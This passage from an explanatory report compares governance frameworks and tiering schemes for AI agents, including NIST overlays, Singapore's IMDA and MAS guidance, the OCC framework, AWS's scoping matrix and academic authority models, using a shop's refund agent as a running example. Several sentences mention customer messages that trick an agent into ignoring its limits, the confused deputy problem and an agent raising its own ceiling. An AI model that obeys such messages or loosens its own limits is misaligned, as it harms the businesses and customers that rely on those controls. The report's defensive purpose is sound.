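- Tier 2: everything in Tier 1, plus testing before launch and a limit on each payment that software enforces.
- Tier 3: everything in Tier 2, plus a daily cap on total payments, an automatic stop if refunds rise sharply, and new tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

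The shop left human review out of these controls because it had already counted it in the autonomy rating. The daily cap probably limits losses the most. If refunds normally total $20,000 a day, a cap of $30,000 would reduce refunds on the worst possible day from $80,000 to $30,000.

The shop made every choice here. A smaller shop might put the top impact boundary at $50,000, which would raise the agent's impact rating to 3. The rule of taking the higher rating also has a flaw, because it would put an unsupervised program that sorts the shop's product photos in Tier 3 as well. Taking the lower rating instead would drop the photo program to Tier 1, but it would also drop the refund agent to Tier 2 and remove its daily cap. Both rules are compatible with the framework, and NIST gives no reason to prefer either.

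### The overlays for AI systems

In a separate cybersecurity project, NIST is developing control overlays for AI that are much closer to a control baseline. NIST first called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), then renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on October 20, 2026, to comply with the president's order on terminology. The overlays will select controls from SP 800-53, the catalogue behind the federal baselines, and adapt them to AI.

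Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) presented the project for NIST in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*. They described existing guidelines as "often very high-level" and wanted guidelines that people could assess consistently. Their method starts with a use case and an assessment of its AI-specific security risks. NIST then chooses and adjusts controls for those risks, and compares them with the controls that organisations already have. For example, the candidate controls against an attacker who corrupts a model include least privilege, change control and checks on the model's inputs. The method assumes that the organisation already has an explicit risk tolerance, so here too the user decides how much risk to accept.

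NIST has proposed five use cases, and plans to cover the two for agents in one volume:

| Use case | Planned volume | Latest material on the project page, October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | NISTIR 8605A | Annotated outline |
| Adapting and using generative AI | NISTIR 8605B | Description in the concept paper |
| Security controls for AI developers | NISTIR 8605C | Description in the concept paper |
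| Using a single AI agent | NISTIR 8605D | Description in the concept paper |
| Using several AI agents together | NISTIR 8605D | Description in the concept paper |

The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. The October update still listed no full draft of any overlay. The volume on agents comes last in the planned order, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

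NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines an agent system as one that can make decisions and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* reports that one example in the concept paper is an enterprise copilot, an AI assistant for a company's staff. Autonomy therefore helps determine which overlay an organisation would use, but nothing NIST has published so far varies the controls within an overlay by how autonomous the system is.

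The only detailed text is the outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) circulated for a workshop in January. It covers two uses. In one, an AI system predicts when equipment will fail and automatically orders maintenance. In the other, it reads CVs and does the first round of screening for a job. The outline works through 11 controls as examples and proposes 48 more.

Six of the 11 requirements are not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay would add requirements as well as explain existing ones. But most of the new text is explanation. NIST doesn't change the wording of any of the 11, and it suggests a value for only one, the frequency of scans for security weaknesses. Even there, it tells organisations to scan at deployment, after significant changes and at intervals they choose.

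NIST labels each control with the stages of a system's life it applies to: training, deployment, maintenance or all of them. It assumes that every system is moderate-impact and that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, so it doesn't vary the controls by impact. A system that can lead to people losing their jobs therefore has the same starting point as one that orders spare parts. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives and intends to revisit this assumption.

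The outline also doesn't distinguish a recruiter who reads every rejected CV from one who reads none. The 59 candidate controls, like the three federal baselines, leave out dual authorization and human review of information flows. Some of the 59 could be useful for agents, including output filtering and fail-safe procedures. NIST mentions AI agents in its guidance on least privilege, where it advises organisations to give people and machines only the access they need.

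The shop could already use parts of the outline. Its refund system is moderate-impact, the level NIST assumes. According to the guidance on impact analysis, a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour, which is a good reason to retest the agent after an update. But NIST selects controls by matching them to known attacks on machine learning, so the overlay, like the federal baselines, has a gap for mistakes that no attacker caused. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy focused on attacks on agentic systems, which could help with the agent overlay and is open for comment until December 18.

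Organisations don't have to use the overlays. According to NIST, they can borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

### The revision and the profile for critical infrastructure

NIST is revising the AI RMF itself. It announced the revision on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page in the first half of 2026 but did not link to a draft. Some vendors' websites describe a draft "AI RMF 2.0", but NIST's own pages show no such document. Under NIST's numbering, 2.0 would mean a major revision and 1.1 a minor one. When it published version 1.0, NIST planned a formal review by 2028.

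The known instructions for the revision have little to do with autonomy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary*. This could affect Govern 3.2, the subcategory on human roles, because it belongs to a category about workforce diversity and equity. The instruction gives NIST no reason to drop human oversight, but NIST might move or renumber the subcategory. A company that cites "Govern 3.2" in its own policies should check the new version when it appears.

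NIST is also preparing a profile for critical infrastructure sectors such as energy and water. On April 7, Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in *Concept Note*. They want the profile to help operators choose ways to manage risk and explain their requirements to suppliers. They note that operators may need AI that behaves predictably, loses function gradually when conditions worsen and fails safely.

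Sheh and Stanley's examples include systems with very different degrees of autonomy. They pair autonomous robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers, and diagnostic assistants with a record of the reasons for each recommendation. This resembles the military approach of requiring more engineering when software acts on its own. However, they present these safeguards only as features that can make a system more trustworthy. They don't rank the systems or set a rule for which safeguards each one needs. When NIST announced the *Concept Note*, it invited operators and suppliers to join a group that would help develop the profile, but it did not yet have a draft to offer them.

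### Whether the framework should be more specific

NIST wanted its framework to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and to work with any AI technology under any country's laws. One good argument for this is that an approval step that makes sense for refunds would be absurd for video compression. Another is that a general framework lasts longer. NIST published this one in January 2023, and its outcome about deactivating a system that isn't working as intended applies to the refund agent as written, while a table of autonomy levels from the same month might already need replacing.

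Another reason for caution is that, according to NIST, experts do not agree on how to measure AI risk reliably, and people can oversimplify or game existing measures. A numerical threshold based on a poor measure would look more precise than it was. A company that operates in several countries may also be glad not to have to reconcile another set of tiers with the European and Canadian ones.

The main complaint is that NIST leaves the hardest decisions to organisations that may be badly placed to make them. A shop with four employees, unlike a bank, has no specialists who can design an impact scale. The framework is also so flexible that two companies can claim to follow it and have no controls in common, so a customer learns little from the claim. NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself create the accountability or incentives that risk management needs, and it left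 evaluating the framework's effectiveness for later.

The variety of the AI framework's users is probably a better argument against giving it tiers than its neutrality about technology. Neutrality doesn't explain the lack of tiers, because FIPS 199 is neutral too, and agencies use its three levels for both payroll databases and weather satellites. Those levels work partly because NIST wrote them for federal agencies, which have to use them and share a definition of serious harm. The AI framework is for everyone from hospitals to toy makers, who share neither the obligation nor the definition.

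That argument is weaker for a narrower group, such as companies whose agents make small payments to customers. These companies face similar losses and could plausibly agree on a few levels of impact and autonomy. NIST could leave the general framework as it is and put such levels in the overlay for agents, where it could revise them as agents change.

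## Guidance written for AI agents by Singapore and by bank supervisors

NIST has so far only described its overlay for agents in a concept paper, but three other public bodies issued guidance in 2026 that covers agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, wrote a framework for any organisation that deploys agents. The OCC wrote one for its bank examiners. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, wrote guidelines on AI for financial institutions. None of these documents is law. All three bodies want stronger controls where a system could do more harm and where people leave more of the work to it, but only IMDA describes many of those controls in detail.

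### Singapore's risk factors

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, launched IMDA's framework in Davos on January 22 (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law. IMDA published version 1.5 in May and updated it on June 5.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's "action-space", or authority, as the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. It defines autonomy as how far the agent can decide how to reach a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that follows a written procedure is therefore less autonomous than one that uses its own judgement, even if both are unsupervised and would be L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

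IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and lists factors that affect each:

| Factor | Affects | Example of lower risk | Example of higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| External systems | Impact | Uses only internal tools | Sends data to outside services |
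| Scope of actions | Impact | Can only read a database | Can also change it |
| Reversibility | Impact | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Finds action points in a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| External systems | Likelihood | Reads an internal knowledge base | Reads the open web |
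| Outside provider | Likelihood | The organisation built the agent | A vendor reveals little about how it works |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent works through fixed steps | Several agents hand work to one another |

IMDA does not give these factors levels or weights, or say how to combine them, so two assessors could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether the agent is too risky to use. The organisation has to judge for itself whether the risk remaining after controls is tolerable.

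IMDA puts autonomy under likelihood because an agent with more freedom is less predictable and so more likely to make errors. Autonomy arguably belongs under impact as well, like access to external systems, because unnoticed errors add up.

### Limits and checkpoints

IMDA's first group of controls limits what an agent can do. An organisation should give it only the tools and data it needs, write a procedure for routine tasks, and have a way to take it offline. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and the organisation should keep a central register of these identities. Normally, the person who authorises an agent should not be able to give it wider permissions than their own, so an employee who may refund only $50 could not set up an agent to refund $200.

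IMDA wants software to enforce these limits where possible. The shop could write "never refund more than $200" in the agent's instructions, but the agent might misinterpret them, or a customer's message might cause it to ignore them. A payment tool that rejects larger refunds enforces the limit whatever the agent does. IMDA suggests more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

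IMDA also wants organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve an action. It gives four kinds of trigger:

- High stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's work.
- Limits that users set, such as a maximum price for purchases.

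Read literally, the second item would require an employee to approve nearly everything the refund agent does, because the agent sends emails and makes payments all day. IMDA probably doesn't intend this, since it accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale, and elsewhere it gives a payment above a set amount as its example of a critical step. The shop could reasonably keep its $200 threshold, but IMDA offers no method for choosing the figure.

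IMDA advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, it says an organisation can require a written reason before someone approves or rejects. Requiring a reason for either decision at least avoids making rejection the harder choice. IMDA also says the system should refuse the action by default if no supervisor is available.

IMDA also suggests tracking how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change what the agent proposes. It warns that a low rejection rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but the rate is hard to interpret on its own. If four of the refund agent's 400 daily proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject 1% of all proposals. A reviewer who caught errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers would reject about 0.14%. Both rates are low, and the shop can't tell which reviewer it has unless it knows how many mistakes the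 agent makes. It could get a clearer answer by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

### Three tiers at an IT help desk

The framework itself has no tiers, but one of its case studies does. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, it scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type in one of three tiers:

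| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves the ticket with the user, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards |
| 2. Moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems | Finds the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3. High severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Software releases, security changes | Nothing |

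Dayos rates the task first and then decides how much autonomy to allow, so an approval step can't lower the tier that requires it. It also rates each kind of request separately. This suits an agent like the shop's, which pays small refunds on its own but needs approval for large ones.

The three answers can lead to different tiers, however. A wrong $30 refund is low severity, as in Tier 1, but not fully reversible, because the money may be hard to recover. Putting refunds in Tier 2 would require an employee to approve each one, which is hardly realistic at 400 a day. Dayos describes no rule for such cases. The boundary between tiers is also open to dispute, because access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, although granting access often means changing permissions.

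The drug company MSD classifies the agent instead of the task, using five levels of "agency" that take account of permissions, human oversight and access to data. Agents at lower levels go through a quick review, those at middle levels need an impact assessment, and those at higher levels may also need an architecture review and testing. MSD is adding software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

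Neither case study is evidence that tiers prevent harm. Dayos reports that it retired the old system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rate for the agent.

### What version 1.5 changed

IMDA revised the framework after feedback from more than 60 companies. It added two of the likelihood factors, system complexity and the use of outside providers. It also expanded its advice on automation bias, including the suggestion to track rejection rates and response times. The revised framework explains how to choose between limits enforced by software and instructions in a prompt.

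Another addition covers risks from several agents working together. In one example, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a threshold. Each may be doing its job correctly, so testing them separately might not reveal the conflict. IMDA also recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes to an agent require a review, since a small change can affect connected agents.

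The new version also covers OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents that launched with few security controls. IMDA advises organisations not to use OpenClaw without modifying it in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. This recommendation, one of IMDA's most specific, would rule out an unmodified OpenClaw agent for the shop's refunds. IMDA also added case studies from more than a dozen organisations, but no scale for rating an agent.

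### The gap in American bank guidance

On April 17, 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their main guidance, dating from 2011, on how banks should manage models, such as the statistical formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), also called Bulletin 2026-13, states that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

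The agencies' definition of a model also left out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore covered a statistical credit score that an employee reads, but not an AI agent that paid refunds or a simple program that paid them by fixed rules. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argued that every department, from procurement to internal audit, would have to update its assumptions. It asked whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes.

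The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for its examiners. The framework covers super intelligence (SI) in general but is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems. The OCC issued it alone, though it had issued the April guidance jointly with the other two agencies. The OCC says the framework creates no new expectations, and banks don't have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

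### Consequence, agency and oversight

The OCC suggests that a bank could classify uses of SI by their potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. It says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that may initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

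Suppose a bank's program refunds any fee under $200 if the customer has not claimed a refund before. If a programming error makes it treat every customer as new, it could refund the same people repeatedly. A language model that drafts internal memos might make stranger and less predictable mistakes, but an employee can correct a memo before anyone acts on it. The April guidance left out systems like the refund program.

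"Transfer of agency" seems to mean how much power to decide and act the bank hands over, which would combine authority with autonomy. The example depends mainly on authority, because the first agent may start a payment and the second may not. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists nine more detailed factors that a bank could consider:

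- the consequence of the decision
- reversibility
- customer and financial impact
- autonomy
- data sensitivity
- explainability
- provenance (where the system and its parts come from)
- permission scope
- interdependencies with other systems

Explainability brings back some of the technical detail that the broad principle sets aside. A bank can check a short list of rules more easily than a language model's reasoning, so a sophisticated system might get a higher rating partly because of how it works.

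The OCC says that when a use has serious consequences, a bank may need tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better plans for dealing with failures. Morrison Foerster notes that the amount of human involvement can also depend on volume. An employee might carefully examine four refunds a day, but probably not 400.

Autonomy affects both an AI system's classification and the controls that follow from it, so a bank has to avoid counting the same approval step twice.

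The framework also has a two-page part on controls and tiers, which gives a method for assigning tiers and defines each one. The OCC labels the method and the definitions "illustrative". It doesn't require banks to adopt these tiers, and an examiner can't treat a departure from them as a violation in itself.

The OCC has reasons to be cautious, since banks vary in size and complexity and it expects to update the framework regularly as the technology changes. But a bank wondering whether its agent needs independent validation learns only that a more consequential use "may warrant" it, and two examiners could give different answers. The framework is still useful to banks because it shows what examiners may ask about.

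### Singapore's guidelines for financial institutions

MAS issued its AI risk management guidelines on October 7, 2026. They cover every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, but they carry more weight than IMDA's voluntary advice because how well an institution follows them can affect MAS's rating of its overall risk.

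MAS consulted on draft guidelines for AI risk management from November 2025 to January 2026. The draft called for controls in proportion to the "risk materiality" of each use of AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS's rating has three dimensions. Impact is how much a use could affect the institution, its customers or others. Complexity concerns the technology and how hard it is to understand. Reliance is how far the institution depends on the AI, including how much autonomy it gives the system and how involved people are.

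Reliance is the closest of the three to an autonomy level, but it is broader. Loan officers who always follow an AI's recommendation rely on it heavily, even if they sign every decision themselves. The "principal basis" test for US federal agencies uses the same idea.

MAS and the OCC appear to disagree about complexity. MAS treats it as one of the main dimensions for rating a system, whereas the OCC would classify systems by what they can do and who oversees them. MAS's approach makes sense if complex systems fail more often or in ways that are harder to detect. It could also lead a bank to pay too little attention to a simple program with access to its payment system. A high rating for impact or reliance could correct this, but only if a low complexity rating doesn't offset it.

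The guidelines will take effect in two stages, as Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and systems for managing risk, from October 7, 2027. They should meet Sections 5 and 6, on controls over the life of an AI system and on the institution's capabilities, by October 7, 2028. For a year, a bank could therefore be expected to manage AI risks but not yet to meet the detailed expectations about controls.

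MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, according to Tan. It also expects institutions to manage the risks of AI from outside suppliers, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions can also use an industry group's handbook, which includes advice on assessing risk materiality. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* describes the handbook as detailed, practical guidance.

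MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial and technology firms published a white paper that proposes verifying and recording an agent's actions before they happen, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Firms have tested the idea in payments and other areas, but it is not part of the guidelines.

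### The refund agent under the three documents

IMDA's framework would suit the shop if the shop were in Singapore. The other two documents are for financial supervision, so the example for them is a bank that uses the same agent to refund card fees.

| | IMDA | OCC | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Any organisation that deploys agents | Bank examiners | Financial institutions |
| Force | Voluntary | Creates no expectations for banks | Supervisory expectations, starting in October 2027 |
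| What to rate | Factors that affect impact and likelihood | Consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight | Impact, complexity and reliance |
| Result | A judgement about whether the remaining risk is tolerable | A risk classification, with illustrative tiers | An assessment of risk materiality |
| Controls | Many specific suggestions | Stronger for more serious consequences | In proportion to risk materiality |

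The agent seems fairly risky on most of IMDA's factors. It moves money, sees personal data, sends emails it can't take back and reads messages that any customer can write. The shop also depends on a vendor for the model. But the shop uses a single agent with only a few tools, and a written refund procedure would reduce the agent's autonomy.

An OCC examiner might focus on the agent's power to pay without approval and on its volume of 400 requests a day, even though each payment is small. Under MAS's approach, the bank would probably rate its reliance on the agent as high because nobody reviews the small refunds. Complexity would also be fairly high if the agent uses a language model, while impact might be low or moderate.

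If an employee had to approve every refund, the agent would look less risky under all three approaches. IMDA would count this as lower autonomy, the OCC as more human oversight and MAS as less reliance. But if the employee approved refunds without reading them, the risk would hardly change. IMDA addresses this problem most directly, by telling organisations to audit whether their human oversight works. Raising the refund ceiling to $2,000 would increase the possible harm under all three approaches.

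### A menu of controls

Of the three documents, only IMDA's gives the shop enough detail to write a control list without inventing most of it. The list might include:

- a separate identity for the agent, with a named employee responsible for it
- access only to the customer records it needs
- a payment tool that rejects refunds above $200
- a refund procedure built into the software
- an employee's approval for larger refunds and unusual cases
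- a rule that these refunds wait if no employee is available
- a log of every action
- a way to take the agent offline

IMDA's framework lists controls but doesn't set a baseline, because it doesn't specify which ones an agent at a given level of risk must have. An organization could say it had consulted the framework whether it chose only the log or all eight controls.

The software company LatticeFlow AI has turned the framework into something more like a baseline. Its *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists 18 risks and 94 controls. The numbering and counts are the company's own, so an organisation shouldn't cite them as IMDA requirements. The company groups the controls by risk, not by tier. One control is to match human approval to an agent's "risk tier", so an organisation would have to define its tiers before applying it.

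The OCC's principle and MAS's guidelines are more general. They call for stronger controls as the possible harm and the bank's dependence on the system grow. A bank could use either to justify spending more on controls for its refund agent than for a drafting assistant. But it would have to set its own rules, or adapt more detailed guidance such as IMDA's, to decide whether the agent needs a daily cap on payments or how large a refund should require approval.

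## Authority models: what a system may do and how independently

The OCC's "transfer of agency" combines authority with autonomy, while other models separate them. Most of those models rate what a system may do, then how closely people supervise it.

### Authority, autonomy and impact

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, calls authority "agency" and defines it as the actions a system is "permitted and enabled" to take. What an organisation permits can differ from what its software enables. Suppose the shop tells its refund agent never to pay more than $200, but the agent's account can pay $10,000. Anyone rating the agent's authority should use $10,000, because a mistake or a deceptive message from a customer could cost the shop that much.

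Either authority or autonomy can be high while the other is low:

| | A person approves every action | Nobody approves individual actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wide authority | Can refund any amount and edit any account, once an employee agrees | Can refund any amount and edit any account by itself |
| Narrow authority | Looks up parcels and drafts replies for an employee to send | Looks up parcels and tells customers where they are, all day |

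Restricting an agent's authority limits its direct impact, as the $200 ceiling does for refunds, but not the harm people do when they act on its advice.

Companies already distinguish between what employees can do alone and what they may do without permission. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this distinction to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. Assessors first rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets the highest autonomy it could have. They then choose an allowed level of autonomy, from A1 to A5, at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the application.

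The allowed levels still combine authority with autonomy, because the agent's scope grows from a single task at A1 to the whole organisation at A5 while supervision falls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a governance scheme called TGP that defines autonomy separately from permission. But the only difference between its top two autonomy levels is that an agent at the top level may delegate to other agents, which is itself a permission.

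### Amazon's four scopes

AWS published its matrix in late 2025. It sorts agents into four "scopes", which it illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings:

| Scope | What the agent does | Agency and autonomy | Some of the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Finds free times, and the user books the meeting | None | Read-only access, fixed steps, time limits |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Suggests a time, and sends the invitation if the user approves | Limited | Strong login checks for approvers, approvals that expire, a record of each decision |
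| 3. Supervised agency | Books the best time without asking, after the user requests a meeting | High | An identity for the agent, live monitoring, automatic shutdown of runaway processes |
| 4. Full agency | Sees in the notes of a call that six people agreed to meet, and books it unprompted | Full | Continuous identity checks, detection of unusual behaviour, a tamper-proof override |

The controls cover six areas: identity, data and memory, logging, safeguards on the agent and its model, limits on its actions, and coordination between tools. For example, an organisation logs approvals at Scope 2, every action and the agent's reasoning at Scope 3, and patterns of behaviour over time at Scope 4. Identity controls help with the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets an agent to do something they have no permission to do themselves.

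The refund agent fits Scope 3 best, because it pays small refunds without approval after a customer asks. But an employee approves its larger refunds, as in Scope 2. It also has only a few tools, whereas AWS describes Scope 3 agents as having high agency and choosing among tools as they go. AWS writes that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy "or vice versa", but agency and autonomy rise together through the four scopes, so no scope is specific to agents with narrow permissions and no supervision.

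AWS's advice on limits has also shifted. In the matrix, Scope 1 has hard-coded limits, while the controls for Scope 4 include "self-adjusting boundaries". In a later post, *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, AWS recommends starting with fixed controls outside the agent, much as IMDA does. It expects some limits to stay in place however well an agent performs, although it thinks specialised AI agents might eventually replace other limits. Fixed limits are safer for the shop, since a $200 ceiling offers little protection if an AI system can raise it.

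### Why one progression was not enough

Huang (2025) proposed a revision of the matrix in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry group. He argued that the name "No agency" is misleading, because a read-only agent still chooses which data to look at and how to combine it, and can leak what it finds. He also objected that a single progression mixes up what an agent can do to data with how independently it works.

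His replacement is a grid. One axis, "data operations", corresponds to what AWS calls agency. The other, confusingly named "agency level", corresponds to what AWS calls autonomy. Huang scores each axis from 1 to 3 and multiplies:

| | Low: a person approves most or all actions | Medium: a person oversees high-risk actions | High: people review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
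| Write-only | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Read and write | 3 | 6 | 9 |

One of Huang's examples is an agent that scans millions of payments a day for fraud. It can flag a payment but not block it. AWS's scopes have no obvious place for this agent, because it is read-only, as in Scope 1, but starts its own investigations, as in Scope 4. In Huang's grid, it is read-only with high autonomy. Its controls mainly guard against mass data theft, and include a cap of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert if one session touches more than 50,000 customer records.

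The scores don't always match Huang's reasoning. He considers the fraud agent "inherently lower risk" than an agent that writes data with a person's approval, but the fraud agent scores 3 and the other agent scores 2. A company that used the scores to decide which agent to secure first would choose the fraud agent, although his argument implies the opposite order.

The refund agent reads and writes with medium autonomy, so it scores 6, and Huang would want advanced security and approval from company leaders. Raising its refund limit from $200 to $2,000 wouldn't change the score, because the grid distinguishes kinds of operation but not amounts. His advice never to widen an agent's data access and its autonomy at the same time would still help the shop, because if errors rose after a change, it would know which change to reverse.

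### Reach and reversibility

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use a finer scale for authority and write mainly about regulated settings such as public offices. They combine the five user roles from Feng and colleagues with five levels of agency:

1. The agent works only with text that someone gives it.
2. It uses safe local tools, such as code in an isolated environment.
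3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Safin and Balta treat authority and autonomy as separate scales but argue that designers must consider them together. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its authority should extend only to what the model can handle reliably alone. Closer supervision makes wider authority workable. Legal requirements for human oversight reinforce this link. Safin and Balta sketch the trade-off as a set of curves, but they provide no data or formula for finding where a real system lies.

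They also propose six ways to move a system around this space. Three change its autonomy: fixed checkpoints, escalation when the agent is unsure, and delegation to other agents. The other three change its authority:

- Adding or removing tools.
- "Fencing" a tool, so that it rejects certain targets or values. A payment tool that refuses anything above $200 is fenced.
- "Staging" a change, so that it stays a draft until someone or something commits it. The shop could hold refunds until a nightly payment run, which would give an employee time to cancel wrong ones.

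Staging could move the refund agent from level 5 to level 4 without anyone approving each payment, but it would reduce losses only if someone looked at the pending refunds before the run.

Safin and Balta describe a public organisation's agent that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert approve every email. As the classifier became more accurate, they dropped this step and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta treat the emails as reversible because a recipient can notice a misdirected document, whereas Singapore's IMDA lists sending messages as irreversible. Both can be right, since a colleague can forward a misdirected form, but revealing a customer's address to another customer can't be undone. The level therefore depends on who receives the email as well as on the tool that sends it.

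### Permission for each action

A single rating doesn't suit an agent that needs approval for some actions and not others. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, instead have developers sort an agent's actions into three tiers:

- Autonomous: the agent may act without review.
- Advisory: the agent may propose the action, but a person has to approve it.
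- Prohibited: the agent may never do it, whatever its instructions.

The tiers are part of a document called an Agentic Delegation Policy, which also covers the agent's goal and stopping conditions, what it may remember, when it hands over to a person, how the team will test it, and what happens when the model changes. Before writing one, the team must justify using an agent at all. In one example, Arora and colleagues reject an agent for reviewing code because the steps are predictable enough for a simpler system.

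The other example is a group of agents that prepares hospital patients for discharge. It may read charts and compare medication lists by itself, and it may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. It must never sign a discharge order or send the instructions to the patient.

For the refund agent, the tiers might look like this:

| Action | Tier |
|---|---|
| Read the record of the customer who is asking | Autonomous |
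| Email that customer about the claim | Autonomous |
| Refund up to $200 | Autonomous |
| Refund more than $200 | Advisory |
| Change a customer's bank details | Prohibited |

One respondent's organisation in the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) divided authority in a similar way. It let agents analyse and modernise old software autonomously but kept people in charge of high-stakes decisions about the software's architecture. AWS's later post also recommends expanding autonomy one type of operation at a time. An organisation would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, and relax approval requirements only where the record supports it.

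The tiers don't limit how often an agent acts, so 400 wrong refunds of $200 would each be within the rules. The shop would have to add a daily cap as a stopping condition. Arora and colleagues spread the policy across prompts, tool definitions, rule-checking software and monitors, but leave translating it automatically into working rules for future research. They developed the idea with two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested it on real systems.

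### Starting from the decision

In *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026) rate a decision's ambiguity and risk before anyone chooses how much authority the AI should have. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determines the answer. Risk depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and how hard it would be to reverse.

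| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, and have a person watch for patterns | Consequential: let AI act within set limits, and have people handle exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let AI experiment while people monitor | Strategic: have AI analyse options while people lead |

Their main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecoms company. Choosing which customers see an advert is routine there, and upgrading a customer's plan is consequential. The company's leaders decided that it must never give a customer a wrong price, and it uses this rule to decide which interactions need a person.

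The shop could have the agent pass ambiguous claims to an employee as well as large ones, if the agent can recognise them. Under the present $200 threshold, a $300 refund for an obvious double charge goes to an employee, while the agent handles a $30 claim that a jumper "looked bluer in the photo", which needs far more judgement.

Sebastian and colleagues based the matrix on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The interviews show how managers think about dividing decisions, but not whether companies that use the matrix make fewer mistakes.

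### Authority models beside control baselines

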